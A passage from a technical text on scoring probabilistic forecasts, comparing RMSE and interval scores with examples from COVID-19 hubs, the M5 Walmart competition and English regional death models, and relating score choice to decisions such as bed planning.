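Their second argument concerns growth. Suppose a model's daily growth rate is wrong by 0.05 for 14 days. The forecast is about half the true count if the rate is too low and about double if it is too high. The absolute error is therefore twice as large for the high forecast, although the model misjudged growth equally in both cases. On the natural log scale, both errors are 0.7.

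Third, a correct forecast has about the same expected score on the log scale for regions of any size when the standard deviation of a count is proportional to its mean, as it nearly is for a negative binomial with a large mean. For Poisson counts, taking the square root has this effect instead.

One test of transforming counts before scoring used the weighted interval score on 92 weeks of forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, covering seven models, 32 countries and horizons of one to four weeks. On the original scale, a tenfold larger median forecast went with a score about seven or eight times as large. After taking logarithms, the expected scores for case forecasts with medians of 10 and 100,000 differed only by a factor of about 2, compared with a factor of more than ten after taking square roots.

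Changing the scale also changed which errors affected the scores most. In Germany, forecasts that kept rising after the May 2022 peak contributed heavily to the original scores, while forecasts that missed the start of the July 2021 upswing contributed little. Scores on the log scale put more weight on missed upswings. Several models changed rank, although the Hub's combined forecast stayed first.

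Logarithms exaggerate differences between small counts. Going from 0 to 1 admission changes log(y + 1) by as much as going from 49 to 99. If a model's intervals often include zero, they can therefore be extremely wide on the log scale, as the Hub baseline's were. Adding a constant larger than 1 reduces the problem, while adding 0.001 made it so much worse that the smallest countries had the most influence on the average.

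Bosse and colleagues show that taking the logarithm of the scores, rather than of the forecasts and observations before scoring, gives an improper score. In their example, the true distribution had a spread of 1 on the log scale, but a forecast with a spread of 0.9 got the best expected score.

Bosse and colleagues recommend scoring on the log scale in addition to the usual scores, and Bracher is one of their co-authors, so they disagree less than it seems with the earlier case for the original scale. A hospital deciding how many beds to staff should care about errors in the number of patients, while an agency watching for the start of a new wave has more reason to use the log scale.

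### The M5 competition

The M5 competition of 2020 shows these choices on a large scale. Walmart supplied daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten American stores from January 2011 to June 2016. Teams forecast the last 28 days of 42,840 series, made up of 30,490 product-store combinations and totals by groupings such as product, department, store and state. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (Nasios and Vogklis, 2023) reports that about 68% of the daily sales at the product-store level were zero.

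One track judged point forecasts. Its measure for each series was the root mean squared scaled error:

RMSSE = √(average squared forecast error over the 28 days / average squared day-to-day change in past sales)

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, explain that they wanted forecasts of average sales, but absolute error would have favoured forecasts close to zero because so many of the sales counts were zero. They averaged the RMSSEs, weighting each series by its recent sales in dollars and giving equal total weight to each of 12 levels of aggregation, from single products in single stores up to all sales.

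The measure takes a root for each series before averaging, so the forecast that scores best on average differs slightly from the mean. For independent Poisson sales with mean 0.6, the best forecast over 28 days is about 0.58. A more practical problem is that the previous day's sales are a poor baseline for shops with a strong weekly pattern. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) therefore scales daily errors by the change from the same weekday a week earlier.

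For the other track, which judged uncertainty, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2021, *The M5 uncertainty competition*) asked for nine quantiles: the median and the ends of the central 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. They considered these enough to describe the whole distribution. They scored forecasts by the pinball loss, divided by the average absolute day-to-day change in past sales and weighted by the value of sales. This measure is therefore related to the weighted interval score, but scaled.

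Different teams won the two tracks. YeonJun Im won the accuracy track by averaging models built from decision trees, and improved on the best benchmark by 22.4%. In the uncertainty track, *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) lists Everyday Low SPLices first and GoodsForecast second, with scores of 0.154 and 0.159. Neither name is in the accuracy track's top 50, although some of their members may have entered it under different names.

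The two tracks shared more methods than winners. Gradient boosting, which builds many decision trees in sequence, was common among the leaders of both. Nasios and Vogklis combined it with neural networks and reached the gold-medal range in both tracks. Within a track, the ranking also depended on the level of aggregation. Im's forecasts ranked between 11th and 13th among the top 50 teams at the three levels for individual products. The method in *A white-boxed ISSM approach* came sixth overall for uncertainty but first at the product-store level, which matters most for restocking shelves.

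The choice of score affected the uncertainty ranking too. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) rescored the top 50 teams' quantiles and found that the logarithmic score favoured forecasts with higher variance, while the continuous ranked probability score favoured those with lower variance.

Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, tested how far the accuracy ranking would hold on similar data. They split the series randomly into halves many times and ranked the top 50 methods on each half. They also compared the rankings for the first and last 14 days of the test. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation:

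| Sales included | Two halves of the series | First and last 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 levels | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| Total sales only | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Single products in single stores | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Methods that did well in the first fortnight did slightly worse than average in the second. This may be partly because the top 50 of 5,507 teams had similar scores, so small changes could reorder them, and because the second fortnight was further into the future. But the product-store rankings were much more stable over the same two fortnights. Hewamalage and colleagues attribute most of the instability to the few large totals, which carry a lot of weight. They still expect broad conclusions, such as the success of decision trees, to hold.

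Researchers still use the M5 data. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) combines the M5 teams' published forecasts and compares the results mainly by RMSSE. The number of series makes such tests look more conclusive than they are, because all the series cover the same 28 days.

The competition also shows why analysts should choose their models before the test. In total, 415 teams beat the best benchmark with the forecasts they had selected as final. If each team could have picked its best submission afterwards, 672 would have.

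### Few misses in short tests

Testing intervals takes more days than testing point forecasts because most days have no misses. If days are independent, the probability that a correct 95% interval has no misses is 0.95¹⁴ = 0.49 over 14 days and 0.34 over 21 days. In a test without misses, the interval score equals the average width, so the model with the narrowest intervals on average gets the best score.

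Suppose the counts are roughly normal and two overconfident forecasters submit intervals that are too narrow, labelled as 95%. The chance that each beats the correct interval over 14 independent days is:

| True coverage of the narrow interval | Long-run score compared with the correct interval | Chance of a better score over 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% worse | about 39% |
| 80% | 36% worse | about 21% |

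A forecaster whose intervals miss four times as often as they should would therefore win about one fortnight in five.

It takes 200 days for a correct 95% interval to have ten expected misses. When the record is shorter, the 50% interval is more informative because it should miss on about seven days in 14, but it provides little evidence about the tails. Adding regions helps only to the extent that their forecasts miss on different days. If a cold snap fills every hospital in the country at once, 50 regions may provide little more evidence about the tails than one.

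### Testing the difference between two models

Busy days affect both models' scores, so an analyst should subtract one model's score from the other's on each day before judging whether the difference could be luck. If each model's daily interval score has a standard deviation of 100 and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the daily difference has a standard deviation of about 45. Treating the scores as uncorrelated would give about 141, which could hide a real difference between the models. For RMSE, the analyst should use the daily differences in squared error.

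The most common test is the one that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. With n days and an average difference of D, the statistic is

D / √(V/n), where V = γ₀ + 2 × (γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the daily differences, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k days apart. In a long test, a value beyond about ±2 would be unusual if the models had the same expected score.

The covariances matter because neighbouring days are rarely independent. If D is 5, the standard deviation is 20 and there are 100 days, the statistic without the covariances is 2.5, which looks like a clear difference between the models. If the correlation between differences is 0.5 one day apart and halves with each further day, V is three times as large and the statistic falls to 1.4, which could easily be due to chance.

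Overlapping forecasts create dependence even when the models are good. A 14-day-ahead forecast from Monday and another from Tuesday share 13 days of events that neither could foresee. The sum in V should therefore run to at least γ₁₃ for this horizon. Bracher and colleagues note that the test has no widely accepted extension to several regions, and that using several horizons raises similar problems. A practical solution is to average the score differences over all regions and horizons for each forecast date and test the resulting single series.

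Block resampling is an alternative that keeps neighbouring days together:

1. Divide the forecast dates into overlapping blocks of, say, 14 consecutive days.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until they contain as many days as the original test.
3. Average the score differences over those days, keeping all regions and horizons for each date.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles of the averages as a 95% range for the difference.

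To get a range for the difference in RMSE, the analyst computes both models' RMSEs from each resampled set of days and subtracts one from the other. The blocks should be longer than the dependence between days lasts, but there must also be many of them. A year contains 26 separate two-week blocks, while a 28-day test contains only two, which is far too few.

A statistical test can't account for misses that the sample doesn't contain. If two models issue intervals of constant width and neither misses in 14 days, the narrower one scores better by the same amount every day. The differences then have no variance, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic is infinite and every resampled average is identical. The analysis would show no uncertainty even if the narrower intervals were much too narrow for their stated coverage. An analyst should count the misses before trusting such a result.

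### Revised counts

Health agencies often revise recent daily counts as late reports arrive, and the revisions can change a score greatly. Suppose a 95% interval runs from 45 to 70 deaths. If the agency first publishes 40 and later corrects it to 55, the interval score is 225 with the first figure and 25 with the second.

Such revisions are common in official data. In August 2025, for example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000 (Saad and Walker, 2026, *Probabilistic Seasonality*). Organisers of a comparison should therefore tell forecasters in advance which version of the data they will use for scoring, such as the figures published four weeks after each day.

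Evaluators also need a rule for obvious errors in the data. In the European comparison, Bosse and colleagues removed about 13% of the weekly observations because the Hub had marked them as anomalies. They also removed a very small number of wildly wrong forecasts to show the effect of logarithms more clearly, but they warn that an ordinary evaluation should keep them. Unlike removing a faulty observation, which affects every model, removing a terrible forecast helps only the model that produced it.

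Models should also be fitted to the data as they stood on each forecast date. Suppose the latest three days of deaths are usually 30% too low when the agency first publishes them. The data available to a live model would show a false decline every day, but the corrected data used to test the same model later would not. Its test scores would then be better than it could have achieved at the time. An analyst therefore needs copies of the data saved on each forecast date.

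## When the two measures prefer different forecasts

RMSE and the interval score can rank two models in opposite orders, even when both scores use the same days, the same data and plenty of draws. Suppose daily admissions have mean 50 and standard deviation 17.3 (a variance of 300), and compare three forecasts, each of which stays the same from day to day. Forecast A has the right mean and standard deviation. Forecast B has the right mean but a standard deviation of only 7.1, as in a Poisson model. Forecast C has the right standard deviation but a mean of 60.

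Expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the outcome. The RMSE is therefore √300 = 17.3 for A and B, and √(100 + 300) = 20.0 for C.

The interval score takes a little more work. A normal approximation is rough for counts but keeps the algebra short. Each 95% interval extends 1.96 of the forecast's standard deviations either side of its mean. If the upper end lies z true standard deviations above the true mean, admissions exceed it by an average of

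17.3 × [φ(z) − z × P(Z > z)]

where Z is a standard normal variable, φ is its density, and days with no excess count as zero. B's upper end is 50 + 1.96 × 7.07 = 63.9, so z is 13.9/17.3 = 0.80 and the average excess is 17.3 × (0.290 − 0.80 × 0.212) = 2.08 patients. At 40 points per patient, that is a penalty of 83 above the interval and, by symmetry, another 83 below it. Adding the width of 27.7 gives 194.

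| Forecast | RMSE | 95% interval | Coverage | Width | Expected penalties | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.3 | 16 to 84 | 95% | 67.9 | 13.1 | 81.0 |
| B | 17.3 | 36 to 64 | 58% | 27.7 | 166.5 | 194.2 |
| C | 20.0 | 26 to 94 | 91% | 67.9 | 27.6 | 95.5 |

A and B have the same RMSE, and C's is worse. C's interval score is fairly close to A's, but B's is much worse. C's mean would have to be about 24 too high for its expected interval score to be as bad as B's.

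### Spread and bias

B has a worse interval score than A because its spread is wrong. For a normal forecast with the right mean, halving the standard deviation makes the expected 95% interval score 90% worse, and doubling it makes the score 68% worse. A wrong spread can be detected from coverage far from the nominal level, and also from how the score divides between width and penalties. Penalties make up 16% of A's score and 86% of B's. If the intervals are much too wide, almost the whole score is width.

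RMSE can also reveal a fault that barely changes the interval score. Suppose a forecast has the right mean, but its 95% intervals are 50% wider than they should be. Its expected interval score is 102.5. Adding a bias of 10 raises this only to 104.0, because nearly every outcome still falls inside the interval. The RMSE rises from 17.3 to 20.0. Bias combined with overly wide intervals shows up as an average error well away from zero, coverage above the nominal level, and few misses, most of them on one side.

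### Skewness and extreme days

A few enormous draws can distort the mean of a forecast without moving its interval. If the highest 1% of A's draws were all 2,000, the forecast mean would rise from 50 to 69 and the RMSE from 17.3 to 25.7. The 95% interval would still run from 16 to 84, and its expected score would still be 81. The sign of this problem is an RMSE that is much lower when computed from medians than from means, as in the New York comparison. Barboza and colleagues reported both versions so that their comparison would depend less on the choice between mean and median.

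When outcomes are skewed, a forecast with the wrong shape can also have a worse interval score without a worse RMSE. Suppose admissions follow the negative binomial with mean 60 and size 4, which has a 90% interval from 19 to 118. A normal forecast with the same mean and standard deviation has an interval from 9 to 111. Its RMSE equals that of the true distribution, but its expected interval score is worse, at 133 instead of 126. Admissions exceed the upper end of the normal interval on 6.6% of days and fall below the lower end on only 0.5%, although the average error is zero.

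A single extreme day affects the two measures differently, because squared error grows with the square of the miss and the interval penalty grows in proportion to it. Suppose two models forecast the same 28 days, and both issue 95% intervals that extend 20 patients either side of the forecast mean:

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Size of errors | 44 on five days, 5 on the rest | 120 on one day, 5 on the rest |
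| RMSE | 19.1 | 23.2 |
| Average interval score | 211 | 183 |

D has the lower RMSE, but E has the lower interval score. Without E's worst day, E would score much better than D on both measures. That day accounts for 96% of E's total squared error and 79% of its total interval score, so the interval score is less sensitive to it than RMSE is, but still hardly robust.

### Coverage level, inputs and chance

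The choice of α can create a disagreement or remove one. These are the expected interval scores of the first three forecasts at three levels:

| Forecast | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.0 | 60.8 | 81.0 |
| B | 47.8 | 84.2 | 194.2 |
| C | 51.3 | 71.1 | 95.5 |

B scores better than C at the 50% level, as it does on RMSE, but C scores better at the 80% and 95% levels, where the interval score penalizes misses more heavily. An analyst who tries all three levels and publishes only one can, deliberately or not, determine which forecast looks better.

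Some disagreements come from the inputs. The RMSE may use medians where it should use means, the interval may come from draws of the expected count, or one measure may cover days that the other leaves out. If the disagreement disappears when both measures are recomputed from the same matrix of simulated counts and the same observations, the inputs caused it.

The rest may be chance. On a day with Y admissions, C's squared error exceeds A's by

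(60 − Y)² − (50 − Y)² = 100 − 20 × (Y − 50)

This difference averages 100, but its standard deviation is 20 × 17.3 = 346. Over 14 independent days, C would have a lower RMSE than A about 14% of the time, and over 21 days about 9%. B has the same mean as A, so C would beat B on RMSE equally often. The interval score is at least as unreliable in a short test, which may contain no misses. A ranking that arose by chance usually changes when the analyst drops a day or two, or compares the first half of the test with the second.

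### Diagnosing a disagreement

Since several of these causes produce similar symptoms, it helps to check them in a fixed order:

1. **Bias.** Average the errors (forecast mean minus observed count) for each model, and compare the result with its standard error. The squared bias divided by the mean squared error is the share that a constant correction would remove, which for C is 100/400, or 25%.
2. **Coverage.** Count the misses above and below each model's intervals separately.
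3. **Width and penalties.** Split the difference between the two interval scores into its parts. B's narrower intervals save 40 points compared with C's, but its penalties are 139 points higher.
4. **Days.** List the days with the largest differences in squared error and, separately, in interval score. Then remove the largest from each list and see whether the ranking survives.

It makes sense to check bias before coverage because bias also lowers coverage. C's spread is exactly right, but it covers only 91% of outcomes, and an analyst who checked coverage first might widen its intervals instead of correcting its mean. In a 21-day test, C's average error has a standard error of 17.3/√21 = 3.8, so a bias of 10 would usually be visible, although correlation between neighbouring days makes the standard error larger.

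A histogram can combine the first two checks. For each day, the analyst finds the share of draws at or below the observed count, then plots these shares over all days. Roughly level bars suggest a calibrated forecast, while a pile near zero means that the forecasts were usually too high. Bracher and colleagues explain that a U shape indicates too little spread and a hump in the middle indicates too much. The histograms for their two influenza models, KCDE and SARIMA, both had humps. If a forecast consists only of quantiles and the counts are small, the outcome may exactly equal one of the quantiles. They handle this by splitting that day equally between the bars on either side.

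### Daily deaths in seven English regions

A study of real daily counts shows how much these checks can establish from published figures. *A computationally efficient framework for realistic epidemic modelling* (Alexopoulos, Birrell and De Angelis, 2026) compares three models of COVID-19 deaths in England's seven National Health Service regions. All three use equations for the spread of infection, with a transmission rate that drifts at random. In the proposed model, the rate can change every day and is correlated across regions. The other two treat the regions as independent and hold the rate constant, one for a week at a time and the other for two weeks.

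Alexopoulos and colleagues fitted the models to 100 days of data from the first wave in 2020 and kept the next 21 days for testing. They computed the interval scores from posterior samples with scoringRules, and the squared errors from the forecast means. They also reported the ranked probability score, which is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for whole-number outcomes. Each cell gives the results for daily, weekly and two-weekly changes, in that order:

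| Region | Interval score | Width of 95% interval | Mean squared error | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South West | 7.59 / 8 / 5 | 15.33 / 15.95 / 7.81 | 12.08 / 16.10 / 30.78 | 1.94 / 2.16 / 3.89 |
| South East | 16.07 / 20 / 21 | 31.19 / 40.57 / 43.38 | 118.00 / 69.98 / 119.06 | 5.84 / 3.95 / 5.24 |
| London | 6.30 / 20 / 9 | 12.52 / 39.14 / 18.38 | 22.69 / 214.00 / 17.90 | 3.04 / 6.99 / 2.64 |
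| East of England | 19.02 / 22 / 20 | 35.62 / 44.76 / 40.00 | 234.04 / 211.44 / 154.32 | 8.70 / 7.43 / 6.46 |
| Midlands | 15.68 / 25 / 22 | 31.67 / 49.52 / 44.10 | 32.83 / 64.85 / 62.11 | 3.34 / 4.29 / 4.14 |
| North West | 14.32 / 27 / 22 | 28.90 / 53.67 / 44.62 | 29.91 / 323.14 / 103.86 | 3.18 / 8.88 / 4.86 |
| North East and Yorkshire | 18.02 / 24 / 25 | 36.38 / 47.90 / 51.19 | 59.15 / 164.48 / 212.21 | 3.85 / 6.36 / 7.48 |

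The interval score and RMSE (the square root of the mean squared error) choose different models in four of the seven regions:

| Region | Best interval score | Best RMSE | Half-width divided by RMSE, for the model with the best interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| South West | Two-weekly | Daily | 0.70 |
| South East | Daily | Weekly | 1.44 |
| London | Daily | Two-weekly | 1.31 |
| East of England | Daily | Two-weekly | 1.16 |
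| The other three | Daily | Daily | 2.4 to 2.8 |

The published table has no average errors or coverage, so the first two checks are not possible region by region. In all seven regions, the model with the best interval score also has the narrowest intervals. The last column divides half the average interval width by the RMSE. For 95% intervals from an unbiased, roughly normal forecast with the right spread, this ratio is about 2. In the four regions where the measures disagree, it is well below 2, which suggests that the intervals with the best score were too narrow for the model's errors. In the South West, the two-weekly model's average half-width was 3.9 deaths and its RMSE was 5.5, so if its intervals had a constant width and were centred on the forecast mean, at least one observed count must have fallen outside them.

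In every region, including those four, the forecast with the better RMSE also has the better ranked probability score. That score also depends on the forecast's spread, so the fact that RMSE ignores uncertainty does not fully explain why it disagrees with the interval score.

A more basic reason for caution is that the interval scores are between 0.48 and 0.64 times the printed widths, whereas the standard interval score can never average less than the interval's width. The February 2026 version does not explain the discrepancy. Without an explanation, readers cannot subtract the widths from the scores to find the penalties, and the choice of model by interval score remains provisional. The table's caption also gives the prediction period as 17 February to 16 June, which would include the days used for fitting, although the text describes a test on the last 21 days.

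Averaged over the seven regions, all three scores rank the daily model first, the two-weekly model second and the weekly model third, with RMSEs of 8.5, 10.0 and 12.3 deaths. This ranking supports Alexopoulos and colleagues' general preference for daily changes more than it supports any claim about a single region, where 21 days of one epidemic is very little evidence. They attribute the proposed model's lower interval scores mainly to its narrower intervals, which are an advantage only if coverage remains adequate.

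They also simulated data, so they knew how transmission had varied. They generated ten datasets with correlated regions and ten with independent regions, fitted three models to 86 days and forecast the next 14. Two models let transmission change daily, one with correlated regions and one with independent regions. The third held transmission constant for two weeks. The paper's text and captions are inconsistent about which RMSE table belongs to which scenario. The main table covers independent regions according to the text, but correlated regions according to its caption.

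The two-week model did worst on both measures, with the highest RMSE in every region in both tables and by far the worst interval scores in both scenarios. The size of its disadvantage varied widely. In the main table, the RMSEs of the correlated daily, independent daily and two-week models were 50, 51 and 53 deaths in one region, but 82, 84 and 360 in another.

The two daily models were nearly tied. The correlated model had the lower RMSE in six regions in one table and four in the other. Its interval scores were slightly better in both scenarios, even when the regions were independent. With ten datasets per scenario, a gap that small could be due to chance.

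### Other comparisons of epidemic models

RMSE and the weighted interval score (WIS) also ranked different methods first in the ensemble comparison by Karami and colleagues, who forecast daily COVID-19 cases in the United States with 19 methods. Their 12 settings combined three waves of infection with different fitting windows and forecast horizons. Simple exponential smoothing, which carries a smoothed recent level forward, had the lowest average RMSE, 37,794 cases. EXP3Stoch had the lowest WIS. It is an ensemble that learns weights for ten models from their recent errors, then picks one model's forecast at random for each day.

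| | Exponential smoothing | EXP3Stoch |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 37,794 | 42,718 |
| WIS | 25,152 | 24,439 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 52.6% | 90.8% |
| Average width of 95% intervals | 53,586 | 203,882 |

The smoothing forecast resembles B. Its centre is good, but its intervals miss nearly half the outcomes. Karami and colleagues made the intervals by adding noise to past cases and refitting each model 300 times. For exponential smoothing, the resulting intervals reflect uncertainty about the smoothed level but not the scatter of future daily cases around it. The smoothing forecast is still only 3% worse than the ensemble on the WIS, which gives most of its weight to the middle of the distribution. The ensemble is 13% worse than the smoothing forecast on RMSE. Comparing 95% interval scores might have shown a much larger gap.

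The method with the lowest WIS also had the lowest RMSE in six of the 12 settings, five of which used only ten days of data for fitting. In three of the other six, the two winners were versions of the same EXP3 ensemble that differ only in whether they average the models or pick one at random, so the measures conflict less than the count of six disagreements suggests. The RMSEs were also calculated from medians, which may explain some of the disagreement.

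For weekly counts, the measures agreed more closely in Rama, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*. One of their methods was a neural network trained to follow the equations of an epidemic. The other, a mechanistic model, simulated the same epidemic with random infections. They forecast weekly infections in two synthetic outbreaks and weekly deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave, up to four weeks ahead. The errors and scores below are relative to a baseline that repeats the last known value, so a value below 1 beats the baseline:

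| Outbreak | Method | RMSE | WIS | 80% interval score | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, synthetic | Neural network | 0.283 | 0.224 | 0.222 | 55% |
| | Mechanistic | 0.222 | 0.191 | 0.191 | 100% |
| Fast, synthetic | Neural network | 0.162 | 0.126 | 0.137 | 32% |
| | Mechanistic | 0.119 | 0.094 | 0.099 | 100% |
| London deaths | Neural network | 2.926 | 2.629 | 2.725 | 39% |
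| | Mechanistic | 4.954 | 3.879 | 4.144 | 44% |

The mechanistic model does better on RMSE and both interval measures for the synthetic outbreaks, and the neural network does better on all three for London, where neither method beats the baseline. On coverage alone, the mechanistic model would have ranked above the neural network in London too, although its errors were much larger. Rama and colleagues explain that the neural network's intervals reflect only uncertainty about the parameters, not the randomness of the epidemic. The network's intervals are too narrow in all three tests.

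The two measures usually ranked the models the same way, but they differed for forecasts four weeks ahead in the slow outbreak. The mechanistic model had the lower relative mean absolute error, 0.118 against 0.142, but the neural network had the better 80% interval score, 0.123 against 0.146. The mechanistic model probably scored worse because its intervals were wide. Its 90% intervals contained every outcome, and early in the outbreak their upper ends reached four to six times the observed count. This comparison covers 27 forecasts of one simulated outbreak and uses medians for the point errors.

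When more models are compared, the scores agree most about which models are best. Bracher and colleagues compared average scores for 26 influenza models over a season, using six scores, including the absolute error of the median, the 80% interval score and the WIS. The same three models ranked highest on all six. The interval-based scores agreed more closely with absolute error than with the logarithmic score, partly because two models had thin tails. The outcomes were weekly percentages of influenza-like illness, and the comparison did not include RMSE, so it is only indirect evidence about daily counts. It suggests that a model with clearly better forecasts will usually rank first on any reasonable score, and that the choice of score matters more among models that perform similarly or have unusual tails.

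### Matching the measure to the decision

When the ranking depends on the score, the choice of score should depend on how the forecast will be used. For the finance office that budgets from the mean, RMSE ranks B and C correctly, because B gives the right expected total for the year while C overstates it by 10 × 365 = 3,650 admissions. Squared error also suits decisions where each additional unit of error costs more than the last, as when a hospital relies first on overtime, then on agency staff and then on transfers to another hospital.

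The bed manager has a different problem. Suppose an empty bed costs one unit and a patient without a bed costs 19. Preparing one more bed is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it is above 1/20, so the manager should prepare the 0.95 quantile. The three forecasts would lead to these results:

| Forecast followed | Beds prepared | Nights without enough beds | Average nightly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
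| A | 78.5 | 5% | 36 |
| B | 61.6 | 25% | 64 |
| C | 88.5 | 1.3% | 40 |

B has the better RMSE, but following it would leave the hospital short of beds one night in four. Following C would leave about ten beds unused a night but cost the hospital much less. The pinball loss at level 0.95, rather than the interval score, fits this decision.

The interval score suits decisions that depend on both ends of the interval. A call centre might employ enough regular staff to answer l calls and keep others on standby for anything up to u. Suppose standby costs one unit per call of capacity, and each call's worth of idle regular staff or missing capacity costs 20. Apart from wages for the calls staff answer, which the forecast cannot change, the daily cost is then exactly the 90% interval score, because 2/0.1 = 20. Real costs are rarely so symmetrical, but the ratio of the penalty to the standby cost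 is a useful guide to α. If each call by which the count misses the interval costs 40 times as much as a call of standby capacity, a 95% interval is a reasonable choice.

The strongest argument for scoring the full distribution is that a health agency publishing one forecast for hundreds of hospitals cannot tailor the score to each of them. The CRPS covers every quantile level, so it serves users with many different cost ratios. But using it still involves a choice about how much the tails should count. The expected CRPS values for A, B and C are 9.8, 10.9 and 11.4, which rank B ahead of C, as RMSE does. The expected logarithmic scores are 4.27, 5.87 and 4.44, which rank C well ahead of B, because B assigns very little probability to days far from 50.

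An agency that worries most about extremes may prefer the logarithmic score, but that score requires the probability of every count, which a forecasting hub that collects quantiles doesn't have. Bracher and colleagues point out that an analyst would have to guess the shape of the tail beyond the outermost quantiles. They add that with 98% intervals for 50 states, even a perfectly calibrated model would have about one outcome outside them every week. If a hospital's emergency plan starts at 100 admissions, the hub could instead ask for the probability of more than 100 and evaluate it with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not).
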